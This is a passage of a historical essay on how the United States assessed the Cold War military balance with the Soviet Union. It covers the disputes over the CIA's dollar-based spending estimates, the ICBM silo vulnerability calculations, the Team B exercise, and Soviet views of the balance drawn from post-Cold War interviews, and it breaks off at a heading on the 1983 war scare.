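| Intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) | 1,100 | 135 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | More than 700 | 390 |
| Bombers | 300 | 0 |
| Fighters | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Tanks | About 15,000 | 5,000 |

The agency was right that purchases can be large without growing. A country that buys 2,000 tanks every year receives 14,000 in seven years. But the table does not show how much larger the Soviet forces became, because new weapons often replaced old ones. Rumsfeld had counted about 1,550 Soviet ICBMs in 1977, and a 1972 agreement had frozen the number of launchers, so most of the 1,100 new missiles must have been replacements. The replacements still mattered because they were better missiles.

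The press release also said that spending trends were not enough to judge Soviet capabilities. That warning applied equally to the years of rapid growth, when Rumsfeld's dollar chart was one of the main pieces of evidence used to argue for a larger American budget.

### The dispute over the dollar gap

Critics of the dollar comparison thought it exaggerated the Soviet effort even when the count of Soviet forces was right. Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, based his criticism largely on the index number problem in *Is There a Soviet-U.S. Military Spending Gap?* (1980), published in the economics magazine *Challenge*. The Soviet Union paid its millions of conscripts very little, but the dollar estimate valued them at the wages of American volunteers. Holzman wanted analysts to take ruble prices into account as well, which would have made the Soviet lead smaller.

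Marshall had objected to the same calculation for the opposite reason. The CIA used American pay rates for Soviet soldiers but assumed Soviet practice for pensions and for services to soldiers' families. Marshall thought this made the dollar figure too low, because American benefits were part of what the United States had to offer to get people to serve. The two criticisms are compatible, since Marshall's applies to estimating what it would cost the United States to field the Soviet force, and Holzman's to using that estimate to claim that the Soviet Union was devoting more resources to defense.

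Another press critique, *The Imaginary Defense Gap*, objected that officials compared the Soviet burden of 12 to 14 percent with the American 5 percent without mentioning that the American economy was twice as large. The objection is fair, but a gap remains after adjusting for size. If the Soviet economy is set at 100 and the American at 200, the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 and the United States spent 10. The article's stronger point was that the comparison left out both sides' allies. The United States had rich allies with large forces of their own, so comparing the two alliances would have been more relevant to a war in Europe.

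The CIA defended the dollar figures as a general guide to the relative size of the two efforts. Dollar values let analysts combine very different forces and see trends that lists of weapons would not show. The CIA called the comparison one of its most requested products, but conceded in the same memorandum that people sometimes misused the results and that the comparison might inspire "as much public confusion as insight." The CIA kept using dollar figures because they were still the most common way to express the total size of the Soviet military.

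Marshall had defended dollar prices in 1975 on practical grounds. He agreed that they would probably make the Soviet effort look larger relative to the American one than ruble prices would. But a ruble comparison required pricing American forces in rubles too, and nobody in Washington knew Soviet prices well. Preliminary ruble comparisons showed the same general trend as the dollar ones. To offset the distortion from dollar prices, he favored publishing other measures alongside the dollar total, especially the number of major weapons each side bought every year.

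How much the objection matters depends on the size of the gap. The CIA's press release put the Soviet lead in 1981 at about 45 percent. A secret CIA briefing put it at about 15 percent in 1983, with Soviet programs costing $235 billion and American ones $204 billion. For both figures to be right on the same basis, American spending would have had to grow about 12 percent a year faster than Soviet spending, so the estimates may have used different prices or covered different items. A lead of 15 percent in dollars is small enough that a modest index number effect could reverse it. Reversing a 45 percent lead would take a larger effect, though the invented case shows that it is possible.

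### What Moscow disclosed

In early 1989 Gorbachev promised to cut the Soviet military budget by 14.2 percent, although Moscow had not yet published a credible figure for that budget. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* reported that, according to the CIA and the DIA, the measures already under way would save less than half of the necessary amount. Those measures included the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts Gorbachev had announced at the United Nations. The remaining savings would have to come from other measures, including deep cuts in research on future weapons.

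In May 1989, Gorbachev announced that the year's defense budget was 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the 20.2 billion the government had previously reported. The disclosure confirmed that the old official figures were far too low, as Marshall, Holzman and the CIA had all assumed. The new figure was still well below the CIA's ruble estimate, so it gave no direct support to Marshall's view that the CIA underestimated the defense burden.

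The announced total also did not show that the CIA had overestimated the burden. It was in official Soviet prices, and Marshall had argued in 1975 that such prices left out much of the real cost of defense. To settle the dispute, analysts would have needed to know what the same labor, steel and scientists could have produced in the civilian economy, which Soviet accounts did not record. The index number problem also remained, because even a complete and accurate Soviet budget would not have shown what American forces would have cost in rubles.

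## The strategic nuclear balance and Team B

Analysts used exchange calculations to estimate how many weapons each side would have left after one of them struck first, which dollar and ruble totals could not show. In the 1970s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. The United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which made up nearly all of its ICBM force.

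### The exchange calculation

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying it. If the two results are independent, the silo survives only when both warheads fail, which has a probability of

(1 − p)².

With p = 0.56, an attack on 1,000 silos leaves 1,000 × 0.44², or about 194. With p = 0.41, it leaves about 348.

The value of p depends on how reliable the missile is and how accurately it delivers its warheads. Analysts describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys the silo whenever it lands within a distance R, then

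p = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)).

A hypothetical warhead with R = 330 meters and a reliability of 0.8 has p = 0.56 if its CEP is 250 meters and p = 0.41 if its CEP is 325 meters. A 75-meter error in the estimated accuracy of Soviet missiles would therefore change the number of surviving silos from 194 to 348. American analysts had to infer that accuracy by watching Soviet tests from a distance.

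A Soviet planner would have had doubts too. Nobody had ever fired ICBMs over the Arctic at real targets, so he could not rule out an error that affected every missile. Individual failures would have troubled him less, because they average out over 1,000 silos. If p really was 0.56, between 170 and 220 silos would almost always survive. The first warhead's explosion might also destroy or deflect the second. In the extreme case where the second warhead adds nothing, 440 silos survive at p = 0.56.

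### What the silo count leaves out

*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, a defense review from late 1976, listed the problems facing a Soviet planner at that time. The planner would probably expect a considerable number of American ICBMs and bombers to survive a Soviet attack, and would almost certainly expect to sink no more than a few missile submarines at sea. He could not count on stopping the bombers, and Soviet missile defenses were very limited. Even with a large civil defense program, he would have to expect heavy casualties and economic breakdown.

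By rough figures for the late 1970s, 15 Poseidon submarines at sea would have carried more warheads than the entire Minuteman force. Each submarine carried 16 missiles with about ten warheads each, so 15 of them would have had about 2,400. The 1,000 Minuteman missiles carried about 2,100.

| | p = 0.56 | p = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving silos | 194 | 348 |
| Warheads in those silos | 407 | 731 |
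| Warheads on 15 submarines | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Total, without bombers | 2,807 | 3,131 |

Lowering p from 0.56 to 0.41 raises the number of surviving silos by 79 percent, but the total number of surviving warheads by only about 12 percent. The total somewhat overstates the submarines' contribution, because Poseidon warheads were much less powerful than those on Minuteman.

Timing was another problem for the attacker. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases in about ten minutes, while ICBMs needed about thirty. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, Washington would have about twenty minutes after the explosions at the bases to fire its Minuteman missiles before the ICBMs arrived. If it timed them to land together, American satellites would detect the ICBM launch early enough for bombers on alert to take off.

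People who feared a Soviet first strike knew that American missile submarines would survive it. Paul Nitze, who had sided with Wohlstetter on the missile forecasts, argued in early 1976 that these might be the wrong kind of weapon to have left. Submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. An American president who had lost the Minuteman missiles could still destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then use its remaining missiles on American cities, so he might give in instead. Washington might even yield in a crisis without being attacked, because it knew that the Soviet Union could carry out such a strike.

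This argument has some force, but it depends on Soviet leaders trusting an untested calculation. They would also have had to believe that a president would hold back after 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil and fallout that would have killed millions. The silo calculation could also worry Moscow. Rumsfeld's review estimated that an American first strike could threaten about a third of Soviet ICBM payload, and the Soviet Union relied more heavily on ICBMs than the United States did.

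### The Team B exercise

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked CIA director William Colby to let outsiders write a competing assessment of Soviet nuclear forces as a check on the official estimates. Colby refused because he doubted that an improvised group could do better than the intelligence agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the experiment in May 1976.

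Bush set up three panels of outsiders, one each on Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft, the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and Soviet strategic aims. "Team B" now usually refers to the third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members included Daniel Graham, the former DIA director, and its advisers included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the panel first met on August 18.

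According to the team's own report, which the CIA has released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team was asked to see whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were "more ambitious and therefore implicitly more threatening" than the official estimates allowed. Nobody asked it to check whether the estimates overstated those aims. The organizers deliberately chose people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little.

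Team B concluded that the National Intelligence Estimates had consistently underestimated the intensity and scope of Soviet nuclear programs. It blamed mirror-imaging. Americans mostly regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimates assumed that Moscow wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. The team thought Soviet leaders were "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded" and had apparently decided that a nuclear war could be fought and won. It believed they wanted superiority over the United States and might feel it was within their grasp. The team also warned of a possible near-term threat that would peak between about 1980 and 1983.

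Team B said it had not attempted "anything like a net assessment." It mentioned American forces only to put certain Soviet programs in perspective, and it did not judge whether the Soviet Union would succeed. This was a reasonable limit for a study of intentions, but some of the team's claims, about how close the Soviet Union was to superiority and the year in which the threat would peak, required a comparison with American forces.

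Team B also criticized the official estimates for including "de facto net assessments" that made Soviet programs seem less dangerous. It meant that the drafters had allowed for American strengths without showing their reasoning. The criticism was fair if readers could not check that reasoning. But the remedy was to compare Soviet and American strengths openly, and Team B left that comparison out.

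### How its forecasts turned out

The Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, is the clearest test of Team B's forecasts. Team B thought Soviet factories might build 500 by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235 that year. Rumsfeld's review listed about 45 in service in late 1976, so the forecast implied an increase of more than 60 a year. The actual increase was about 26 a year. In 1979 Moscow promised not to build more than 30 a year, which may account for part of the difference. Team B also wanted the United States to treat the Backfire as an intercontinental bomber, but the agencies disagreed among themselves on this question.

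Missile accuracy is harder to check because the true figures were Soviet secrets. Team B argued that official estimates had understated how quickly Soviet missiles were improving. In 1985, according to press reports, the CIA decided that the SS-19, one of the missiles that seemed to threaten Minuteman, was about a third less accurate than it had thought. The DIA disagreed. An error of that size would be close to the one in the example above, but Team B would not have been alone in making it. Rumsfeld's review had also expected the new Soviet missiles to be a major threat to Minuteman by the early 1980s.

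Team B's reasoning was weakest on antisubmarine warfare. According to the official estimate, the Soviet Union was unlikely to find a way to track American missile submarines within ten years. Team B pointed to a large Soviet research effort, including methods that did not rely on sound, and objected that the chance of success was greater than zero. It also complained, with reason, that the U.S. Navy would not release data both teams needed. But it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed a tracking system without American intelligence recognizing it. No system that could reliably find the submarines has come to light since.

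Soviet military spending also followed a different path from the one Team B's account suggested. The team saw no evidence that Soviet leaders were ready to cut the military budget to raise living standards. Soviet leaders did not cut it, but the CIA later estimated that its growth was already slowing.

Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the arms control agency in the late 1970s, concluded that all the team's specific claims about weapons were wrong. Wrong forecasts are not necessarily threat inflation. The Backfire forecast, for example, may have been an honest guess about a factory that had only recently begun production. The suggestion about a hidden antisubmarine system is closer to inflation, because the team treated a lack of evidence as a reason for concern.

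### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders reply that its subject was Soviet thinking, and that the official estimates had neglected it. The team pointed out that a 1964 estimate had said there was no reason to believe the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American ICBMs, yet by the early 1970s the Soviets had more. It also said that later estimates often dismissed Soviet doctrine as rhetoric for domestic use. The team thought the agencies had written more about each Soviet ICBM system than about why Moscow was building such a force.

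In an internal memorandum that gives this complaint some support, a CIA official cited another intelligence office's admission that there had been little demand for detailed analysis of Soviet objectives. The official thought this was no longer true after Team B. A draft CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), seriously considered that the report might be a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction." The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that the official estimates of Soviet strategic aims and capabilities still needed improvement.

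Pipes defended the exercise in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), published in *Commentary*. He argued that large, accurate missiles with several warheads made sense for attacking silos, while a country that only wanted to threaten cities did not need them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) goes further and calls the official assessments of the time "divorced from reality." It reprints parts of Team B's report but omits the sentences saying that the members had been chosen for their somber views and had not attempted a net assessment.

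The political scientist Richard Betts distinguished between how Soviet officers planned to fight a nuclear war and what Soviet leaders hoped to achieve without one. Few experts denied that the military plans were offensive, but there was also considerable evidence that the leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war. On this reading, Team B was right to ask the agencies to study doctrine, but it inferred too much from it about the leaders' willingness to take risks.

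The Senate committee mainly criticized how the exercise was run. The panel represented only one segment of opinion. It also spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Someone then leaked the results to the press, where they appeared in garbled and one-sided form. The team's report is dated December 1 and the official estimate December 21, according to the CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*, so the official drafters had time to respond to the team's arguments. Bush later concluded that such a process could be manipulated for purposes other than accuracy.

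Marshall's known part in the exercise was small. He was one of six experts Team B thanked for briefing it, but he was not a member or an adviser. The report does not record what he told the team, and nothing in it shows that his office wrote or approved any of it. His views partly overlapped with the team's. He had argued since the 1960s that American analysts misread Soviet decisions, and his 1975 criticism of the CIA's spending estimates agreed with the team's. But he had also warned against treating Soviet forces as the product of a single plan, while Team B described Soviet policy as very purposeful.

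### The review sent to Ford

While Team B was working, the government was conducting a broad review of defense policy that covered American forces. Ford ordered it on September 2, 1976, and seven interagency groups prepared the material. The review's assessment of the present was fairly calm. It concluded that the Soviet Union had achieved "rough equivalence" in strategic forces and that a planner in Moscow contemplating an attack would face "formidable" problems.

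The review's outlook for the next decade was less reassuring. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 2,300 long-range missiles by about 1980, with 800 to 900 of them carrying multiple warheads. Even at three warheads each, those with multiple warheads would have carried enough to aim two at every Minuteman silo. Rumsfeld told Ford that changing conditions made it questionable whether current programs would meet U.S. needs in the 1980s.

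The review recorded three opinions on Soviet aims and did not choose between them. Some officials thought that Moscow did not expect to be able to devastate the United States within ten years without being devastated in return, though it probably wanted to come out of a war in the stronger position. Others thought, much like Team B, that Moscow aimed to be able to fight and win a nuclear war and that Moscow considered this achievable. A third group believed that nobody understood Soviet aims well enough to make them the main basis for planning American forces.

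The review also showed how a comparison could lead to different purchases. As the silos became vulnerable, the United States could rely more on submarines and bombers, or it could build an ICBM that could survive an attack and so keep three kinds of force. With three, the failure of one kind would remove a third of American capability instead of half. The review found that a warhead on target cost about the same from a bomber, an ICBM or a submarine, so keeping all three added little expense beyond development costs.

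Ford's review had little visible effect on the budget. Rumsfeld described the cost estimates as "extremely rough" and said that the president's advisers had not agreed on them. Defense spending had begun to rise faster than inflation before Ford ordered the review. He lost the election in November and sent Congress his last budget only a few days before leaving office, as *The Carter Defense Budget* (1977) notes. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who joined the new administration, wrote in his *PRM/NSC-10 Comprehensive Net Assessment Interim Report* (1977) that Ford's review provided useful analysis but "no fundamentally new conclusions" about strategy.

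### Carter's net assessment

President Carter ordered a new study on February 18, 1977, in the White House's *Presidential Review Memorandum NSC-10* (1977), usually called PRM-10. The Defense Department led a review of military strategy and forces, while Huntington led a simultaneous net assessment from the staff of the National Security Council. He had a central staff of four, plus six task forces for regions of the world and five for topics such as nuclear forces, technology and intelligence. His assessment was broader than most of those by Marshall's office because it included economic strength, alliances and political appeal.

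The leading foreign policy and defense officials discussed the result on July 7. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, all of them agreed that the two countries were roughly equal in overall military power, with different strengths, and that the United States was well ahead in most other respects. They described the strategic nuclear balance as one of "relatively stable essential equivalence." They also named three uncertainties: the growing accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet civil defense, and the apparently better protection of Soviet command posts and communications.

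Huntington reported that the trends in the assessment were generally less favorable to the United States, including in strategic forces, but that planned American and allied programs could halt or reverse some of the most important ones. In *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* (1977), he predicted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would find parts of the assessment too optimistic and that some State Department officials would find its view of Soviet forces too gloomy. He advised Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to keep the meeting away from details, because "every specialist will find something wrong in his area."

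When officials turned the findings into policy in August, they argued over the wording and made changes that were not based on new calculations. The draft said that trends in "many" areas had gone against the United States. Spurgeon Keeny of the arms control agency thought this was too strong, and the group changed "many" to "several," according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1977). The Joint Chiefs had the opposite worry and doubted the claim that the right programs could halt the adverse trends in Europe by the early 1980s.

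Budgets did not clearly follow the assessment either. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced changes to Ford's budget on February 23, five days after Carter ordered the study. Carter canceled the B-1 bomber on June 30, a day after the date on the assessment's overview report and a week before the committee discussed it. NATO had already agreed in May to aim to raise spending by about 3 percent a year after inflation, and the August policy paper repeated the commitment to spend more.

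*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* (1977) explains that the two halves of PRM-10 also lacked a systematic link, because the group studying forces had not had the net assessment to work from. Brown considered the force study's cost estimates too rough for budget decisions and thought the net assessment too optimistic about the balance in Europe. But he adopted one of the net assessment's main ideas, that the United States should compete where it had an advantage, especially in technology.

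The fear about silos had a clearer influence on what the government bought. In 1979 Carter approved the MX, a large new ICBM that would move among many shelters so Soviet planners would not know where to aim. Ronald Reagan campaigned on closing a "window of vulnerability." But in 1983 a commission Reagan had appointed recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. It reasoned that the silos should be judged together with the submarines and bombers, because an attack on one kind of force would give the others warning.

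### The joint assessment of the early 1980s

In the early 1980s the Pentagon and the CIA began a joint comparison of Soviet and American nuclear forces. The CIA's official estimate for the next decade, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92*, left out any comparison with American forces. It argued that simple comparisons of offensive weapons could not show how well Soviet forces would fight, and said that the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence would soon issue a joint assessment.

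The work took longer than expected. The CIA memorandum *Status of the Joint Net Assessment* (September 27, 1983) reported that officials at both agencies were still reviewing a draft summary. The main report had three long chapters, one comparing the forces and two describing how the Soviet Union and the United States each approached the balance. This plan gave Soviet thinking the attention Team B had demanded, and added the comparison of forces missing from its report.

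The memorandum does not give the joint study's conclusions or name the Pentagon office that worked on it, so it does not show whether the study was less alarming than the official estimate. The study cannot have prompted Reagan's military buildup, which was in its third year by then.

### Method and people

The two reviews of 1976 and 1977 gave a less alarming picture of the current balance than Team B did, though they raised some of the same concerns about the future. Part of the difference came from method. A comparison of the two sides has to account for submarines that the attacker cannot find, and Rumsfeld's review did so even though he wanted larger defense budgets. Team B could discuss the Soviet desire for superiority at length without addressing the obstacles to achieving it.

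But Team B's conclusions also depended on who its members were. The analysts who wrote the official estimates had mostly the same intelligence and also concentrated on Soviet forces, yet they reached milder conclusions. This may have been partly because of the unstated comparisons that Team B complained about, and partly because the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders were cautious. Team B's organizers had chosen its members for disagreeing with that assumption.

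Nitze's work shows that a comparison of both sides' forces could be as alarming as a threat assessment. He based his 1976 argument on a calculation of how a nuclear exchange would end. He measured the result by the missile payload each side would have left, which favored the large Soviet missiles, and found a growing Soviet advantage. An analyst who counted surviving warheads, or asked whether the United States could still destroy the Soviet economy, would have been less worried.

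Officials could also use comparisons to argue for more money. *The Failure to Defend Defense*, an article critical of Reagan's defense secretary and CIA director, noted that the government had published comparisons of American and Soviet forces every year for a decade to support the president's defense budget. It argued that Reagan's officials were no longer making the case well enough.

These episodes do not show how much the method mattered and how much the people did, because both changed from one study to the next. In 1976 Bush could have appointed a second panel of experts with less pessimistic views, given both panels the same intelligence, and asked each to include American forces in its assessment. If both panels had then become less alarmed, the likely reason would have been the comparison with American forces.

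## How the Soviet side saw the balance

A second panel in 1976 would still have judged the nuclear balance by American measures. Soviet leaders had their own measures, and those mattered more for deterrence because it works only if the rival believes that an attack would bring it unacceptable losses. A net assessment therefore has to include the rival's calculation, even when that calculation is wrong.

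American and Soviet calculations could differ a great deal, as they did over the Minuteman silos. Washington worried that the silos were vulnerable. Their exposure worried Moscow too, but for a different reason. Soviet officers studied satellite photographs of the silos and saw thin overhead cover, with missiles grouped close to each other and to their launch control centers. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that the Soviet high command concluded that missiles so exposed must be first-strike weapons.

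Part of the difference came from how each side measured damage. Soviet planners intended to destroy silos with explosions at ground level, while American analysts used a measure that favored explosions in the air. Hines (1995) found in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that each side seemed to assume the other measured damage the same way it did. John Hines, a former Army officer who had analyzed Soviet forces in Washington in the 1980s, thought his colleagues had missed how worried Soviet planners were about their own silos. The Soviet Union shortened its launch times so that it could launch before American warheads arrived, but American analysts saw this as preparation for a first strike.

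### The correlation of forces

Soviet officials called their version of the balance the "correlation of forces." GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a set of papers from Congress's audit agency, contains much of what American analysts had learned about it. In one paper, John Battilega and Judith Grange explain that the phrase had a narrow sense and a broad one, which covered political, economic and moral strength as well as armies. Soviet leaders judged this broader correlation largely by intuition, and thought it had shifted in their favor in 1917, 1949 and around 1970.

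Military staffs calculated the narrower "correlation of forces and means." The simplest index was a ratio of similar items, such as tanks to tanks, and officers wrote these ratios on their operational maps. Other indices allowed for accuracy, reliability and rate of fire. Soviet writers wanted to include morale and leadership but mostly found it impractical, so their scores had some of the same gaps as American ones.

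The Soviets differed mainly in how they used the results. Soviet theory held that war follows laws, and staffs searched their own military history for the ratio of forces that each kind of operation had required. They then asked whether they could reach that ratio at the decisive place and time. Hines reported in another of the GAO papers that Soviet planners thought an overall ratio of between 1 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 was enough to let them mass three or four times NATO's strength in a few sectors 20 to 40 kilometers wide.

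The arithmetic is simple if the defender spreads its forces evenly. An attacker with an overall advantage R who puts a share f of its force on a share s of the front has a local advantage of

R × f ÷ s.

To reach a 4 to 1 advantage on a tenth of the front with equal forces overall, the attacker must send 40 percent of its force there. The other 60 percent then holds nine-tenths of the front at a ratio of 0.67 to 1. With an overall advantage of 1.5 to 1, the attacker needs to send only 27 percent and still outnumbers the defender elsewhere. This calculation leaves out the defender's reserves, which NATO would have moved toward the attack once it saw where the attack was coming. But Soviet historians could point to the 1941 counteroffensive outside Moscow, which succeeded although the Red Army was outnumbered 1.5 to 1 overall.

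Soviet staffs also measured their own decision-making. They subtracted the time needed to carry out an operation from the time available, and had to collect reports, decide and issue orders in the time left. If a strike had to hit a NATO division within twelve hours and would take eight hours to carry out, the staff had four. American weapon scores did not include decision-making.

This knowledge made the balance in Central Europe look worse for NATO. Many American experts thought Lussier's middle case, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.7, suggested a stalemate, while a Soviet planner would have considered it enough for a breakthrough. But Soviet planners also expected heavy losses in an offensive. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for the General Staff, told Hines that they expected the first operation to advance 500 kilometers in five to seven days. By then they would have lost half their tanks,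 and half of the remaining force would have outrun its supplies.

American analysts had pieced together most of this from Soviet publications and lectures at the General Staff's academy. Kenneth Brower, another contributor to the GAO volume, warned that the open literature might contain deliberate disinformation. The lectures were better evidence, but they taught officers how to fight and did not show whether Soviet leaders wanted to fight.

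### Asking the other side

After the Cold War, Marshall's office sponsored a study that put such questions to Soviet officials. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the resulting report by the contractor BDM, contains interviews with 22 Soviet and seven American officials and analysts, including Marshall. The Soviet interviewees had planned operations, commanded rocket forces, directed missile institutes and supervised arms factories for the Communist Party. The most informative was General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine from 1977 to 1988.

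Hines began the interviews around 1990. He asked everyone the same questions where he could, tried to interview people alone so they would not coordinate their answers, and went back to the best informed over several years. Many of them disliked being taped, so some of the interviews survive only as notes or as summaries he wrote from memory.

Nearly all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. They cited the accuracy of American missiles, Washington's refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Pershing II missiles that NATO deployed in Europe in the early 1980s, which could hit Soviet command posts with very little warning. The memory of the German surprise attack of June 1941 influenced all their planning.

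The witnesses confirmed that the Soviet Union had wanted nuclear superiority, but they said this was mainly for safety. They thought an equal balance was unstable because new technology could upset it quickly. By Soviet estimates, greater accuracy and other changes had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

Few Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war. A Defense Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union would lose even if it struck first. During an exercise in 1972, officers told Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button to launch practice missiles, and that he asked whether it was definitely an exercise. Team B had been right that Moscow sought superiority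 and that its officers prepared to fight a nuclear war, but it had overestimated how confident Soviet leaders were of winning.

### Preemption

Soviet officers planned to strike first if they saw the enemy getting ready to launch. They called this preemption and distinguished it from starting a nuclear war. In Europe, Batenin said, they expected to see NATO crews fitting warheads to missiles, and they listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network. American war plans also included a preemptive option.

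A simple calculation shows why fear matters so much here. Suppose that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, as in the 1972 briefing, and that a Soviet preemptive strike would reduce the toll to D million. A leader who cared only about Soviet lives would strike first if

q × 80 > D,

where q is the chance that an American attack is really coming. If striking first would still leave 60 million dead, he would have to be more than 75 percent sure. If it would leave 20 million dead, 25 percent would be enough. The General Staff's pessimism about nuclear war was therefore a reason for caution, but a bad enough scare could have outweighed it.

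Burr and Savranskaya note that American officials had come to play down the chance of Soviet preemption. In a crisis, they might have put their forces on alert to look firm without realizing that Moscow could take this as the start of an attack. Brezhnev renounced preemption in 1980, according to the interviews, but the Americans could not be sure of that at the time.

### Who decided what the Soviet Union built

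Hines concluded that American analysts had more often exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness than understated it. A few made the opposite mistake and thought Moscow had accepted equality. Defense secretaries and national security advisers had generally done better than the analysts who briefed them, because they looked at the data themselves and ignored interpretations that made little sense.

He thought the analysts' most important mistake was to underestimate the arms industry. They assumed that the Soviet military ordered the weapons it wanted, so they looked for a military purpose behind every large program. Vitalii Kataev, a former Party official who had helped oversee the industry, recalled a factory director asking Defense Minister Dmitrii Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them. The director asked how else he would feed his workers, and Ustinov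 took the missiles.

Soviet officials also overestimated the United States. Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet researcher, told Hines that around 1971 he had worked on a study of how much American industry could produce for a war. The study concluded that within a few months the United States could be building 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. In 1977, the United States had 75 attack submarines in total. Officials used the estimate to justify Soviet weapons programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and Blagovolin came to believe that those programs had helped ruin the Soviet economy.

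### How far to trust the witnesses

Hines acknowledged that memory is selective and that people defend their institutions. Kataev, for instance, insisted that the United States had developed the MX missile in the 1960s, years before the program began. The witnesses disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had deployed a system to launch its missiles automatically after an attack. Hines could not check such claims in the archives, where almost all documents from after 1963 were closed, so he relied partly on his own experience to judge them.

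The witnesses also had reasons to slant their accounts. Arming out of fear looks better than arming out of ambition, especially after losing. General Staff officers could blame the arms industry for waste they had helped defend. Kataev's story about the missiles is more credible than their complaints because it reflects badly on the industry he had worked with.

Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the report. When he circulated it in September 1995, he noted in an accompanying memorandum that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya read the memorandum as showing that he doubted the claim that industry had determined the size of Soviet forces. This is a little surprising, because he had argued since the 1960s that Soviet organizations did not simply carry out a single plan.

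Even honest officers could report only their own calculation, and the political leaders might have had a different one. Batenin said that by 1987 many in the General Staff thought they finally had everything they needed for a rapid offensive across Europe, protected by the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile. That December Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating the SS-20. He owned the three-volume work in which Danilevich had set out the strategy but, according to Batenin, never read it.

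### Making the rival spend

Knowing what a rival fears also shows where it will spend money. A cost-imposing strategy favors programs that the rival will spend heavily to counter. Marshall had laid the groundwork for this approach in his 1972 report on long-term competition. The usual example is the bomber. The Soviet Union had very long borders, and its leaders already favored air defense. If the United States kept building bombers, the argument went, Moscow would buy radars, interceptors and antiaircraft missiles to protect its territory. Money spent on these defenses would not be available for weapons that could attack the United States.

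The approach became official policy in 1986, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made "competitive strategies" a theme of his annual report to Congress. Planners were supposed to use lasting American strengths against lasting Soviet weaknesses and to think several moves ahead about how Moscow would respond. A program could succeed by imposing costs on the Soviets or by making their existing weapons less useful.

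The cost that bombers imposed on the Soviet Union is the difference between what it spent on air defense and what it would have spent without them. Nobody can observe the second figure, but Batenin's account suggests that it may have been high. The chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, wanted to abolish the separate air defense service and divide its units between the air and ground forces, but Ustinov kept it. If Soviet leaders were that attached to air defense, much of the spending would probably have continued without new American bombers.

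The interviews contain better evidence about other weapons:

| American program | Soviet response, according to the interviews | What it says about imposing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple warheads (MIRVs) | The Soviet Union quickly developed its own | The response cost money but made Soviet forces more dangerous |
| More accurate missiles | Designers proposed mobile missiles in the early 1960s, but the defense minister later blocked some of the work | A threat may not produce a prompt response |
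| The Space Shuttle | The Soviet Union built a shuttle, Buran, over the Defense Ministry's objections | Moscow wrongly thought the American shuttle was a military system, so the cost was an accident |
| Reagan's plan for defenses against missiles | Several witnesses described a forced effort to catch up, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev said cheap countermeasures were possible | The cost is uncertain |

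Hines concluded that American programs influenced the quality of Soviet weapons much more than their quantity, which depended mainly on the arms industry's need to keep its factories busy. But he also wrote that Moscow had badly strained its economy by building more weapons to make up for better American ones. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless American pressure added to an effort that was already too large.

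Total Soviet spending shows no clear response either. American defense budgets rose quickly in the early 1980s, but Soviet spending kept growing slowly. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* cites the argument that Soviet leaders had capped this growth before Gorbachev came to power. They could still have moved money from missiles to air defense without changing the total. The formal policy is even harder to test, because it began only three years before Gorbachev promised to cut the military budget.

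### The war scare of 1983

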